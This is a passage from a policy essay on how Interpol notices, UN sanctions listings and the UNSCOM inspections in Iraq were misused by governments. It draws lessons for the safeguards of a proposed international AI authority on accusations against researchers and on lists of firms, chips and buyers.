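| Diffusion asking for an arrest | Countries the sender chooses | After recipients have it by email, but before it appears in the shared database |
| Other notices and diffusions | All members, or countries the sender chooses | While members can already see it, with a warning that the review is unfinished |
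| Police message | Countries the sender chooses | Usually only if headquarters learns of a possible violation |

A bureau must use a diffusion if its request does not qualify for a notice, and headquarters should suggest one when the information is too thin for a notice but good enough for a diffusion. These rules help police who have an urgent but incomplete case, but they also let a bureau circulate an accusation too weak for a notice. The email that carries an arrest request warns that headquarters has not authorised it. Police who receive it can wait for the review, but nothing stops them from acting immediately.

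Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a Russian company that produces magnesium and rare earths, some of them for military hardware. The government wanted to nationalise the company. In June 2022, the authorities accused him of abetting the misappropriation of funds. He fled to France, and Russia sought his arrest through an Interpol diffusion. Pestrikov complained to the CCF, which told him in April 2024, seven months later, that Interpol had removed the request. The CCF called the Russian information "formulaic" and found that the case had a "mostly political dimension".

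For nearly two years he could not leave France. According to JURIST's account of the BBC's reporting, he also could not rent a flat and his bank accounts were frozen, although a diffusion of this kind only asks police to make an arrest. Three months before Russia accused him, Interpol had begun requiring its headquarters to approve every Russian notice and diffusion. Either the reviewers approved a request that the CCF later found to be political, or the request was sent without their review.

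Russia was already using diffusions this way before the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, Italian police detained Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian theatre director, as he was about to fly home from Naples. Russia accused him of fraud at a Moscow theatre he had run until 2014. He says the charge was false and could only be explained by his public criticism of Putin. He spent 35 days in jail and two more months under house arrest, and Interpol eventually removed the request as political. The case makes it harder to argue that stricter screening of Red Notices pushed Russia towards diffusions, since Russia was already using both.

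Police can also write to each other over Interpol's network without issuing an alert. In February 2023, the Moscow bureau asked Armenian and German police for information about Armen Aramyan, whom a Russian court had sentenced to community service. The bureau did not mention that he was an exiled journalist who had founded a student news outlet. The Turkish bureau gave Moscow detailed information about Lyubov Sobol, an ally of the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Gleb Karakulov, a defector from Putin's security service. Aramyan told the BBC that he did not expect Germany to hand over his address, but that "even some tiny bits of information" would help the Russian authorities.

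A message is harder to challenge than a notice because the sender does not normally record it in Interpol's databases, so there may be no file for the target to find or the CCF to delete. Interpol's rules bar headquarters from reading messages between other countries without permission unless it learns of a possible violation, which protects abusive police as well as honest ones. If headquarters read every message, it would hold a great deal of sensitive police correspondence, and many governments would probably move their messages elsewhere.

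Governments can also use Interpol's database of stolen vehicles to stop a person, as Belarus did when it reported Veronika Tsepkalo's car as stolen. Nearly two months after the false report came to light, Interpol removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from the database. Some of those entries may have been genuine, but Interpol evidently thought the problem went beyond Tsepkalo's car. Reviewers have little information for identifying refugees and activists when an entry describes a car.

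### Japan's pursuit of Paul Watson

Democracies also use Red Notices against activists, though less often. In 2012, Japan obtained one for Paul Watson, a Canadian environmental campaigner who had led protests against Japanese whaling ships in the Antarctic. The notice stayed in place for thirteen years. In 2024, Watson spent five months in prison in Greenland before Denmark refused to extradite him. In June 2025, Interpol acknowledged "the political elements" in the case. Watson told Disclose that he had missed his brother's funeral because he could not return to Canada.

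Unlike Belarus, Japan has independent courts, and it did not need to hide a political dispute behind an unrelated tax charge, because Watson's campaigners had obstructed its whaling ships. Reasonable people can disagree about whether other countries should have helped to arrest him, but taking thirteen years to decide is much harder to justify. Keith and Jahnel want European governments to stop enforcing Belarusian alerts unless extra checks support them. This would help people like Hnyot, but a safeguard aimed at notorious governments would not have helped Watson.

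### Measures against abusive members

Interpol can impose "corrective measures" on a country that repeatedly breaks its rules. These range from closer review of everything the country's bureau sends to suspension of the bureau's right to use the system. A long suspension needs the approval of Interpol's Executive Committee. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Interpol announced that headquarters would have to approve all Russian notices and diffusions. This was the first time it had publicly placed a member under such supervision. Three months later, it extended the measures to emails from Russian police.

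In January 2025, the Interpol staff responsible for corrective measures wrote in a memo that Russia was still committing "flagrant violations" of the rules, citing messages about critics of the war and about people whose notices Interpol had already found improper. In April, Russia was still one of six countries under closer monitoring, along with Belarus and Syria. Turkey was under no corrective measures, although its share of improper files was higher than most countries', according to another memo from that January.

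Interpol then relaxed the controls on Russia, probably only in part. Disclose reported in one article that Interpol had lifted the measures and in another that it had eased them. According to JURIST's summary of the BBC's findings, Interpol quietly dropped some of them in 2025. The decision is hard to understand so soon after the January memo, unless Interpol had seen an improvement it has not made public. Secrecy also weakens the measures, because a border officer who does not know that Interpol distrusts a country has no reason to treat that country's alerts with suspicion.

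In Amnesty International's *Misuse of Interpol Red Notices to Target Dissidents a Grave Institutional Failure* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas, one of the organisation's directors, called for an independent investigation and said that Interpol must be willing to suspend states that misuse its system. In November 2025, United Nations experts had complained to Interpol about Red Notices for two exiled human rights defenders from El Salvador. A lawyer cited by JURIST said that UN special rapporteurs had never written to Interpol before.

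Interpol told the BBC that some of the accusations rested on factual errors or a misunderstanding of how its system works, but did not answer Disclose's questions about Moscow. Jürgen Stock, then its secretary general, had defended its screening of requests in an article for Euronews (2023). He conceded that even one improper notice was too many, but wrote that the task force judges each one on the information available at the time. This is a fair answer when Interpol receives evidence of persecution only after publishing a notice, such as when the target has just claimed asylum. It does not explain why Interpol took so long over Watson or why it let Russia send further messages about people Interpol had already cleared.

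Interpol also helps catch dangerous people. Disclose credits it with a part in the arrests of Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, whom an international court later convicted over the Srebrenica genocide. *Interpol Arrests 85 Fugitives As Part Of Wider Operation* (Wadhawan, 2025) describes a six-month campaign against gangs and drug traffickers in Latin America, the Caribbean and Europe. Successes like these are the best argument against expelling abusive countries, since Russia also asks for the arrest of real murderers, but they are no reason to avoid reading Russian requests carefully or making refusals public. Closer review would delay some genuine arrests, but suspending a country would prevent many more.

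### The Silver Notice

Interpol's General Assembly met in Hong Kong from 30 November to 3 December 2026. LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026), a repost of the organisers' announcement, lists resolutions on tracking down fugitives, protecting child victims, AI-enabled crime and quality standards for national bureaus. The standards could reduce sloppy requests, but none of the listed resolutions directly addressed political abuse. A year earlier, in Marrakech, the Assembly had also left the screening of notices unchanged. Its only amendment to the data-processing rules deleted an article on stolen art notices that nobody used any more, according to *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026).

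In Hong Kong, the delegates voted unanimously to make the Silver Notice permanent. Interpol (2026) describes it as a way for police to request information about assets linked to a person's crimes, such as fraud, corruption or drug trafficking. Interpol began a pilot in January 2025. IHR Advisors, the firm Keith co-founded, reports that 52 countries took part. Italy requested the first notice, to trace the property of a senior mafia member. During the pilot, Interpol published more than 300 Silver Notices and diffusions, and police used them to investigate assets worth 2.5 billion US dollars.

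Keith told Tatlow that the Silver Notice would help trace criminal money but could be very harmful to dissidents. He argued that it has fewer checks than a Red Notice, that banks will freeze or close accounts at once, and that removal could take months or years. His claim about banks is a prediction, since a Silver Notice asks for information and does not itself freeze assets. It is plausible, because Pestrikov lost access to his accounts over a request that only concerned his arrest. Interpol's general procedure lets members see notices other than Red ones before the review is complete. If Silver Notices follow this procedure, a bank or police force could act on a false accusation before Interpol had finished reviewing it. Requiring approval before publication, as for Red Notices, would remove this risk but would also give real criminals more time to move their money.

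### Accusations against AI researchers

An AI authority that accepted members' accusations against named researchers or firms could be even easier to misuse than Interpol, because a treaty would make the accusations look legitimate. Interpol's Repository describes a person charged with exporting, without a licence, products that have both civilian and nuclear uses. Interpol would usually accept this charge despite Article 3, because governments have agreed to suppress such exports. If a treaty also made unauthorised AI training an offence, a government could bring that charge against a critic who worked in AI, and the authority would have little reason to suspect a political motive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would make this worse by presuming that unauthorised development aims at superintelligence. Unlike Interpol, the authority could send inspectors to confirm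 that a large training run had happened before it named anyone, because such a run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could not do the same for an accusation that a researcher had shared a forbidden method, because a conversation leaves no comparable trace. The authority should therefore require much stronger evidence before it acts against individuals. It should also apply the same checks to informal requests, such as a question about where a researcher lives, because Russia got information about Sobol and Karakulov without needing a Red Notice.

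## UN sanctions lists

Governments are free to ignore a Red Notice, but they must enforce a UN listing. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts that duty above their other treaties. The committee that keeps the sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL (also called Islamic State) can therefore shut a person out of banks and airports almost everywhere.

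The UN Security Council named no individuals in its sanctions of the 1990s. It began sanctioning individuals partly because the trade embargo on Iraq had hurt the whole population, and it first listed one, the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, in April 2000 (Biersteker and van den Herik, *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, 2026). UN officials expected the targets to be political leaders. "No one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset", one senior official recalled.

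### How a name gets onto the list

Any government can propose a name. It fills in a standard form identifying the person and attaches a statement of case, which explains how the person meets the Council's criteria, such as financing or planning attacks for Al-Qaida or ISIL. The Council calls these sanctions preventive, so the government need not have charged the person with a crime. The government can ask the committee to keep parts of its case confidential.

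Committee members then have ten working days to object. If none does, the name joins the list and the UN publishes a short summary of the reasons. Interpol automatically sends a Special Notice to police in all its member countries, according to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-sixth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025), written by the experts who advise the committee. Governments must impose the usual asset freeze and travel ban, and stop anyone from supplying the person with arms.

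Banks do most of the asset freezing by comparing their customers' names and birth dates with the list, so a clerical error can lead them to freeze the wrong person's assets. On 30 March 2026 the Security Council's ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions committee listed Hamidah Nabaggala, a Ugandan charged with financing a bombing in Kampala. Three months later it changed her year of birth from 1996 to 1989 (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry*, 2026). In between, any bank that relied on the birth date could have missed her or blocked another woman with the same name.

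A listed person can lawfully receive money for food, rent or a lawyer only if a government first asks the committee for an exemption. Between 2022 and mid-2025, the monitoring experts counted 25 requests from six governments, covering 11 people on a list of more than 250. Some of the others were dead or in hiding, but the experts concluded that governments were not applying the freeze properly, which suggests that many listed people live on money they are not supposed to have.

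The committee does not hear the target before it decides, because someone who knew a freeze was coming could empty an account in minutes. That justifies secrecy only until the bank has frozen the account, but in the early years a person could stay on the list indefinitely without a hearing.

### Why members rarely objected

In 2001 the committee's members had only 48 hours to respond to a proposed name, and the Council did not require a statement of case until 2005. The evidence was usually secret intelligence, which the proposing government might show to a close ally or to nobody. A diplomat who wanted to object usually had no evidence to cite against a government that claimed to have proof, and would look terrible if the person later turned out to have paid for an attack. Agreeing was easy because the freeze normally applied to residents of other countries. Members who hoped to propose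 names of their own also had a reason not to object.

The longer deadline and the written case give members more to work with, but members still cannot test intelligence they have not seen. In its 2004 report, the US 9/11 Commission complained that waiting periods had removed the element of surprise, so that governments would freeze little money. Biersteker and van den Herik propose adding clear standards of evidence and detailed reasons for each listing. These need not delay the first freeze, because a government could meet both requirements when it proposes a name.

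### Al-Barakaat

Al-Barakaat was the largest money-transfer company in Somalia, which had no working banks after its government collapsed in 1991. Somalis abroad used it to send wages home, and it also ran telephone services. Its founder, Ahmed Nur Ali Jim'ale, managed it from Dubai.

On 7 November 2001, eight weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush accused Al-Barakaat of raising and moving money for Al-Qaida. Federal agents raided its American offices that day. The United States also asked the UN committee to list the network, and on 9 November the committee did so with no objections. The European Union copied the names into its own law within days.

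Three of those listed, Abdirisak Aden, Abdi Abdulaziz Ali and Yusaf Ahmed Ali, were Swedish citizens born in Somalia. They were involved in the Barakaat International Foundation, the Barakaat network's branch in a Stockholm suburb. Sweden could not object because it had no seat on the Security Council, and EU law required its banks to freeze the men's accounts. The UN rules had no exemption for food or rent until December 2002. Supporters in Sweden collected money for the three men, although the freeze prohibited anyone from giving them any.

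The Swedish government asked the United States for its evidence, found it unconvincing, and in early 2002 asked the committee to take the men off the list. Removal also needed consensus, and the United States blocked the request with support from other members. That August it agreed to remove Aden and Abdulaziz Ali, who had signed statements distancing themselves from Al-Barakaat. Yusaf Ahmed Ali stayed on the list until 2006. The foundation stayed on until 2009, a year after the EU's highest court ruled in its favour in a joint case with the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi.

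The 9/11 Commission staff's *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* (2004), by John Roth, Douglas Greenburg and Serena Wille, reconstructs how the listing came about. The United States had a policy of announcing a major group of names about every four weeks to show the world that it was serious, and Treasury analysts had to assemble their files quickly. After the listing, FBI agents travelled to the United Arab Emirates, where the authorities and the company let them read Al-Barakaat's books and interview its managers, including Jim'ale. The agents could not substantiate any link to terrorism. The books also suggested that the company had earned far too little to have diverted the millions of dollars a year that American officials had alleged.

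American prosecutors won convictions against some people who had worked with the network for transferring money without a licence, but none for financing terrorism. Some money may still have reached an armed group, since the company moved cash in a country at war and kept limited records of who received it. Treasury officials continued to defend the listing of the parent company. But investigators examined the books only after the committee had closed the business, and by then thousands of Somali families had lost savings or their usual way of receiving money.

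The committee removed Jim'ale and the remaining companies in February 2012, after a review by the Ombudsperson, an independent official whose post the Council had created in 2009. On the same day, a separate UN committee for Somalia listed him for allegedly helping the armed group Al-Shabaab. That committee removed him two years later.

### Holds on goods for Iraq

A single committee member's objection could have blocked the listing of the three Swedes in November 2001, but no member had a reason to object. The consensus rule let any member with a strong interest stop almost anything. The UN's sanctions on Iraq are the largest example.

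The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Its sanctions committee for Iraq, known as the 661 Committee after the resolution that created it, decided which civilian goods could enter the country. From December 1996, under the Oil-for-Food programme, Iraq could sell oil to pay for these goods, while the UN controlled the money. Iraq signed contracts with suppliers, UN staff checked the paperwork, and the committee approved each contract unless a member placed a hold on it. A hold had no time limit, and a member that asked the supplier for more technical details could keep the hold in place after receiving them.

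By the spring of 2002, committee members had put contracts worth about $5 billion on hold. The United States was responsible for roughly nine-tenths of the total and Britain for most of the rest. Joy Gordon, an American philosopher who obtained many of the committee's confidential papers, described the results in a 2002 *Harper's* article and in her book *Invisible War* (2010). The blocked goods included water tankers, dialysis and dental equipment, fire-fighting gear, and machinery for making milk and yoghurt. In early 2001 the United States held up $280 million worth of medical supplies, including infant vaccines, because it feared that Iraq could grow a weapon from the weakened germs in them. Biological weapons experts told the press that this was not feasible, and the United States soon lifted the hold.

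American officials had grounds for suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden a biological weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995, and a water tanker can carry other liquids. But one delegation's doubt was enough to block a tanker, even if the committee had not agreed that it was dangerous. Iraqi civilians suffered, and how many died as a result is unknown. Iraq's government also delayed orders and distributed goods badly, and Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli showed in 2017 that it had rigged the best-known survey of child deaths.

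Members were much less vigilant about corruption. UN staff told the committee about roughly seventy contracts with suspiciously high prices, a sign that suppliers were paying kickbacks, and no member placed a hold on any of them for that reason. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, found in 2005 that Iraq's government had collected about 1.8 billion dollars in kickbacks and illegal surcharges from more than 2,000 companies. Most holds were placed because one government feared weapons, so they did little to protect the programme's money.

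In May 2002 the Council replaced case-by-case approval with a long list of items that could have military uses. Experts from the UN weapons inspectorate and the IAEA compared each contract with the list, and goods not on it went through without the committee's approval. The blocked total then fell because the reform took the first decision away from diplomats and tied it to a published technical standard. The reform came almost twelve years after the embargo began and less than a year before the invasion that ended it.

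### Masood Azhar

Masood Azhar, a Pakistani cleric, founded the armed group Jaish-e-Mohammed after India released him from prison in 1999 in exchange for the passengers of a hijacked airliner. The UN committee listed the group in October 2001 but did not list Azhar, its leader, until May 2019.

India first proposed Masood Azhar, the leader of Jaish-e-Mohammed, for the sanctions list after the Mumbai attacks of 2008, and China blocked the proposal. India tried again in 2016, after gunmen attacked its air base at Pathankot. China placed a hold on 31 March and turned it into an objection at the end of December. This timing followed the sanctions committee's guidelines, which allow a hold to last six months, with up to three more in special circumstances, before a member must object or let the proposal pass. In 2017 the United States, Britain and France proposed Azhar themselves, and China stopped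 the proposal in the same way. Chinese officials said they needed more time to study the case and that members did not agree. Jaish-e-Mohammed is based in Pakistan, a close partner of China and an old rival of India.

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed forty Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed the attack. The same three governments proposed Azhar again, and China placed another hold in March. The United States then circulated a draft Security Council resolution that would have listed him directly. China could have blocked it only with a public veto. On 1 May China dropped the hold, and the committee listed Azhar. The published reasons for the listing did not mention Pulwama.

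The time limit on holds did not help India, because a member could place a hold, object when it expired and do the same to the next proposal. The threat of a public vote seems to have worked better, although years of Indian diplomacy and a mass killing also put pressure on China. The listing appears to have achieved little. According to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), Azhar announced a women's wing of Jaish-e-Mohammed in October 2025, though one government told the monitoring team that the group was defunct.

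Western governments use holds as well. In September 2025, newspapers in India and Pakistan reported that the United States, Britain and France had blocked a proposal by Pakistan and China to list the Baloch Liberation Army, which attacks Pakistani forces and Chinese projects. The group is violent, but this list covers only people and groups tied to ISIL or Al-Qaida. Some governments told the monitoring experts that the Baloch group shared training camps with ISIL's regional branch, while others saw no association at all. If there was no association, the hold correctly enforced the committee's rules. Because members do not have to publish their reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell such a hold from one that protects an ally.

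### The list in late 2026

The list has shrunk slightly in 2026. The monitoring experts counted 252 individuals and 89 entities (groups, companies and charities) in December 2025. Adjusting those counts for the additions and removals the committee has since announced gives about 245 individuals and 88 entities by late November 2026, assuming it made no others.

| Date | Change | Individuals | Entities |
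|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Count by the monitoring experts | 252 | 89 |
| 27 February 2026 | Removal of Al-Nusrah Front, also known as Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham | 252 | 88 |
| 26 and 30 March 2026 | Three people added | 255 | 88 |
| 21 May 2026 | Seven people removed | 248 | 88 |
| 24 October 2026 | Three people removed | 245 | 88 |

The committee now rarely adds names to the list. It added one in 2025, and the experts warned that the list was failing to keep up with the threat. Since 2022 their reports had named 123 people and groups that governments linked to terrorism but that were not on the list, including Abdul Qadir Mumin, whom some governments believe to be the overall leader of ISIL. Holds may explain some of these omissions. In other cases, governments may never have proposed the name, since preparing a case takes work and a fighter in hiding has few bank accounts to freeze.

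The March additions did not close these gaps. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) announced the listing of Sami Jasim al-Jaburi, a senior ISIL finance official whom Iraq had captured in 2021. A second Council release the same day announced that of Abd el Hamid al-Khatouni, and Nabaggala followed four days later.

Outdated names can stay on UN sanctions lists for years. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026), from August, confirms that the Philippine commander Isnilon Hapilon died in October 2017, but keeps him on the list. It also keeps a Pakistani charity described as inactive. Until then, the entry for Umar Patek, whom an Indonesian court convicted over the 2002 Bali bombings, had listed him as imprisoned, although he had left on parole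 in 2022 and was running a business in Surabaya, which is hard to reconcile with a freeze on all his assets. The committee now reviews entries regularly, and in November it amended 81 more, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 81 Entries* (2026), a post on a specialist website. These corrections help banks identify the right person, but they do not test whether the original accusation was true.

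The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) records that six of the seven people whom the committee removed in May were dead or reportedly dead. The seventh was Abdul Rehman Makki, a leader of the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, whose death newspapers had reported in December 2024. China had delayed his listing for about seven months in 2022, roughly a third of the time he then spent on the list before he died.

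The other important removals followed a change of government in Syria. Ahmad al-Sharaa, who had led Al-Nusrah Front, took power in December 2024 while still under a UN travel ban. In the first half of 2025 the monitoring experts recorded 19 trips by him and his colleague Anas Khattab, and in seven cases nobody had submitted a proper exemption request. The Security Council removed both men by resolution in November 2025, with China abstaining. In the committee, China could have quietly placed a hold on the removals, an option it did not have in the Council.

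The committee removed the group itself three months later, by consensus (Arab News, *In major policy shift on Syria, UN Security Council lifts sanctions*). Three men whom the committee had listed for raising money for the group or commanding its fighters stayed on the list until October 2026, when the government that had proposed listing them asked for their removal (Mr. Sanctions, *UNSC removes 3 from ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions*, 2026, reprinting the UN's announcement). Governments can reasonably lift sanctions on a former enemy who now runs a country and cooperates with them, but the conduct of al-Sharaa's subordinates can hardly explain why they stayed on the list for almost a year after he had left it.

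The rule on holds appears unchanged. For a time in early 2026, the committee had no chair, so the Council's president had to sign its letters.

### Lists of firms, chips and buyers

An AI authority would probably keep lists too, of firms that may not buy advanced chips, of restricted chip models, or of buyers suspected of reselling them. A listing could ruin a young company faster than Al-Barakaat's destroyed its business, because its cloud provider could cut off its computing power within minutes and its researchers would soon find other jobs. Listing chips is easier, because engineers can compare a chip with a written specification, much as experts checked goods for Iraq after 2002, and no government needs a veto over the result. Judging whether a buyer intends to break the rules depends on evidence, much of which would be secret. The authority could freeze new chip deliveries immediately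 but let the freeze expire after, say, thirty days unless independent reviewers with security clearance had read the full file and found it sufficient. A member that blocked a listing should have to publish its reasons, and after a fixed period the proposal should go to an open vote, so that a government protecting its own company would at least have to do so in public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty gives the United States and China vetoes, so a small firm in a third country could easily be listed, while a large American or Chinese company would be almost impossible to add.

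## Inspections and intelligence agencies

A sanctions committee usually has to take a government's word for its accusations, but inspectors can check them on site. This access also makes inspectors very useful to spies, because they can enter buildings that no foreign agent could reach. Inspectors, in turn, often need secret intelligence to know which buildings to enter. In Iraq in the 1990s, this exchange of access and intelligence helped to end a UN inspectorate. Since 2025 Iran has accused the IAEA of something similar, on much weaker evidence.

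### What inspectors collect and who sees it

At a uranium enrichment plant, IAEA inspectors compare the operator's records with the material. They weigh cylinders, measure how far the uranium has been enriched, check seals and collect footage from the agency's own cameras. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because a few microscopic particles can reveal that somebody handled uranium in a building years earlier. The agency also keeps the plant's design information, which could help a rival engineer copy the plant or an air force choose which part to bomb.

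Each country's inspection agreement requires the agency to keep what it learns confidential. But the Director General has to report to the Board, and his regular reports on Iran go to all member states, including Israel and the United States. These reports are less detailed than the inspectors' files, but they have typically listed how much uranium Iran holds at each level of enrichment and how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich it) are running. News agencies often obtain them within hours.

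Governments also pass information to the inspectors, such as satellite pictures, records of suspicious purchases, accounts from defectors and stolen documents. In early 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and that September Israel's prime minister said publicly that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near the city, was a secret nuclear store. IAEA inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain, which gave the agency its own evidence about a site Israel had identified.

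A finding made this way is much stronger evidence than the tip that led to it. The findings as a whole can still be one-sided, because governments mostly inform on their enemies. Inspectors could report accurately on every site they visit but go only to those that one group of countries wants inspected.

### UNSCOM in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until the inspectors were satisfied. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its experts.

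Iraq was supposed to declare its weapons, but it hid many of them. Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), an American television documentary, shows how this concealment pushed UNSCOM towards the methods of an intelligence agency. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were chasing a convoy of trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In 1992 inspectors waited for days outside the agriculture ministry while the Security Council did nothing. They left when someone tried to stab one of them.

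The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. The UN employed nobody who could interpret the plane's photographs, so UNSCOM recruited people from intelligence services. David Kay, who had led the 1991 inspections, called working with intelligence agencies "a bargain with the devil". One recruit, the former US Marine intelligence officer Scott Ritter, was unhappy with the CIA's analysis. With the permission of UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, he took the pictures to Israel, where analysts matched them with their own information. In return, the Israelis saw American images of Iraq.

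In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and revealed how much the inspectors had missed. UNSCOM then began listening to Iraqi radio traffic. The fullest account is an article by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman in *The Washington Post* of 8 January 1999. Klevnas copied it to a mailing list on the Iraq sanctions in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. According to the article, control of the operation changed hands halfway through.

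Ekeus approved the listening in 1996. Inspectors carried commercial radio scanners and recorders around Iraq, and couriers took the tapes to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The recordings included warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming. The decoded tapes arrived too late to help with those inspections, but UNSCOM learned from them how the concealment worked. The units hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so UNSCOM could not listen to the concealment effort without also hearing his security. Ekeus says he told members of the Security Council this in early 1997.

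In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping, and its National Security Agency (NSA) replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that relayed intercepts by satellite to its headquarters in Maryland. American officials said this was safer, since Iraq might have killed an inspector caught with a scanner. Ritter said Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the results. Israeli analysts had supplied full transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones, and only to UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. At one point UNSCOM's staff were so suspicious that American officials let them visit the NSA to look at the raw material.

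The two phases deserve different judgments. In the first phase, UNSCOM ran an intrusive operation for the purpose the Council had given it. Ritter told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that when his team heard anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". Nobody outside the team could check that, but at least the UN was deciding what to keep. After March 1998, one member state decided what to pass on, and UNSCOM could not tell what was being withheld.

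### The hidden antennas

A separate operation is harder to defend. UNSCOM staff had to drive to Iraqi weapons sites to change the tapes in their video cameras, so the United States offered to build radio relays that would send the pictures to Baghdad. According to a *Washington Post* report of 2 March 1999, summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the American technicians who installed the relays in 1996 hid antennas in them to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The technicians did not tell UNSCOM, and most of what they collected had nothing to do with banned weapons.

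In this case, a member misused equipment that an international body had accepted in good faith. Ekeus told Frontline that whoever ordered the operation had shown "a fatal lack of judgment". Gellman, who reported the story, compared the relays to a Trojan horse.

### What inspectors said and what governments admitted

Ritter resigned in August 1998. He first complained that Washington and the Security Council would not back aggressive inspections, and only later accused the United States of taking over UNSCOM's intelligence work. He told Frontline that when he raised his suspicions about an American operation, Duelfer advised him to stop looking into it or face the FBI. By then the FBI was investigating Ritter for passing secrets to Israel, so he had a reputation to defend. Several of his former colleagues disputed parts of his account.

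Butler called the idea that Washington had co-opted him "a belly laugh". He told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that he had reduced the use of foreign intelligence in 1998 and had refused some proposals that might have compromised UNSCOM. But he also knew that some of his staff were secretly passing reports and assessments to their home governments, and he said he did not mean the Americans. UNSCOM had required its inspectors to sign contracts promising never to do this. About forty countries had helped UNSCOM, including Russia and France, and Butler thought some of the governments complaining loudest about American spying had been fully briefed by their own people.

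American officials at first denied using UNSCOM to gather intelligence for their own purposes. On 7 January 1999, after newspapers had published much of the story, they confirmed the radio monitoring to the *Post*. They said that Washington had given UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Saddam, though it had proved of little value. They considered the extra information a bonus within UNSCOM's mandate. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly on the hidden antennas. Later in 1999, Inter Press Service reported that American officials had acknowledged that intelligence agents working within UNSCOM planted listening devices.

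The UN was slow to find out that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence. On 6 January 1999 a spokesman for Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that Annan had no evidence "of any kind" that it had done so. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) reported that the spokesman softened this statement the next day.

### The end of UNSCOM

Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections in August 1998 and backed down in November under threat of attack. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq had again failed to cooperate fully, although the IAEA said it had received enough cooperation for its own work. American and British forces began bombing the next day and continued for seventy hours. Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq* records that the two governments had given the order on 13 December, two days before Butler's report. Russian,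 Chinese and UN officials accused him of writing to suit Washington. He answered that the report "danced to nobody's tune". The timing of the order does not prove the accusation, but it made his report look like a formality.

The bombs hit the headquarters of Iraqi security bodies that UNSCOM had been tracking, and the home of the official who ran both the concealment and Saddam's protection. Ritter said one target was a barracks that only his team had known about. Butler doubted this because the Pentagon had many other sources. Nobody has shown publicly that inspection data guided the strikes, but because of the black boxes and the antennas, few people could confidently rule it out.

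The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return. Reports of the spying came out in the following weeks and made a return much harder to argue for. Inter Press Service wrote that they had "battered the inspectors' credibility", so that Washington and London could not push for the old arrangement. The spying was only one of the reasons UNSCOM did not return. Russia, China and France already wanted to ease the sanctions, and Kay argued that the Iraqis, not the Americans, had undermined UNSCOM.

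By then, UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and dealt with more than 88,000 chemical munitions, according to *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999). A panel of experts chaired by Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, concluded that the bulk of the banned programmes was gone. UN inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. Four months later, the United States and Britain invaded over weapons that Iraq no longer had in any significant quantity, as a team under Duelfer found in 2004. A trusted inspectorate working there throughout might not have prevented the war, but it would have left much less uncertainty about Iraq's weapons.

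### One-way intelligence

Amorim's panel recommended that an inspectorate's relationship with intelligence services be "one-way only", with governments giving information but getting none in return. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, adopted the rule. Its staff were UN employees instead of experts on loan.

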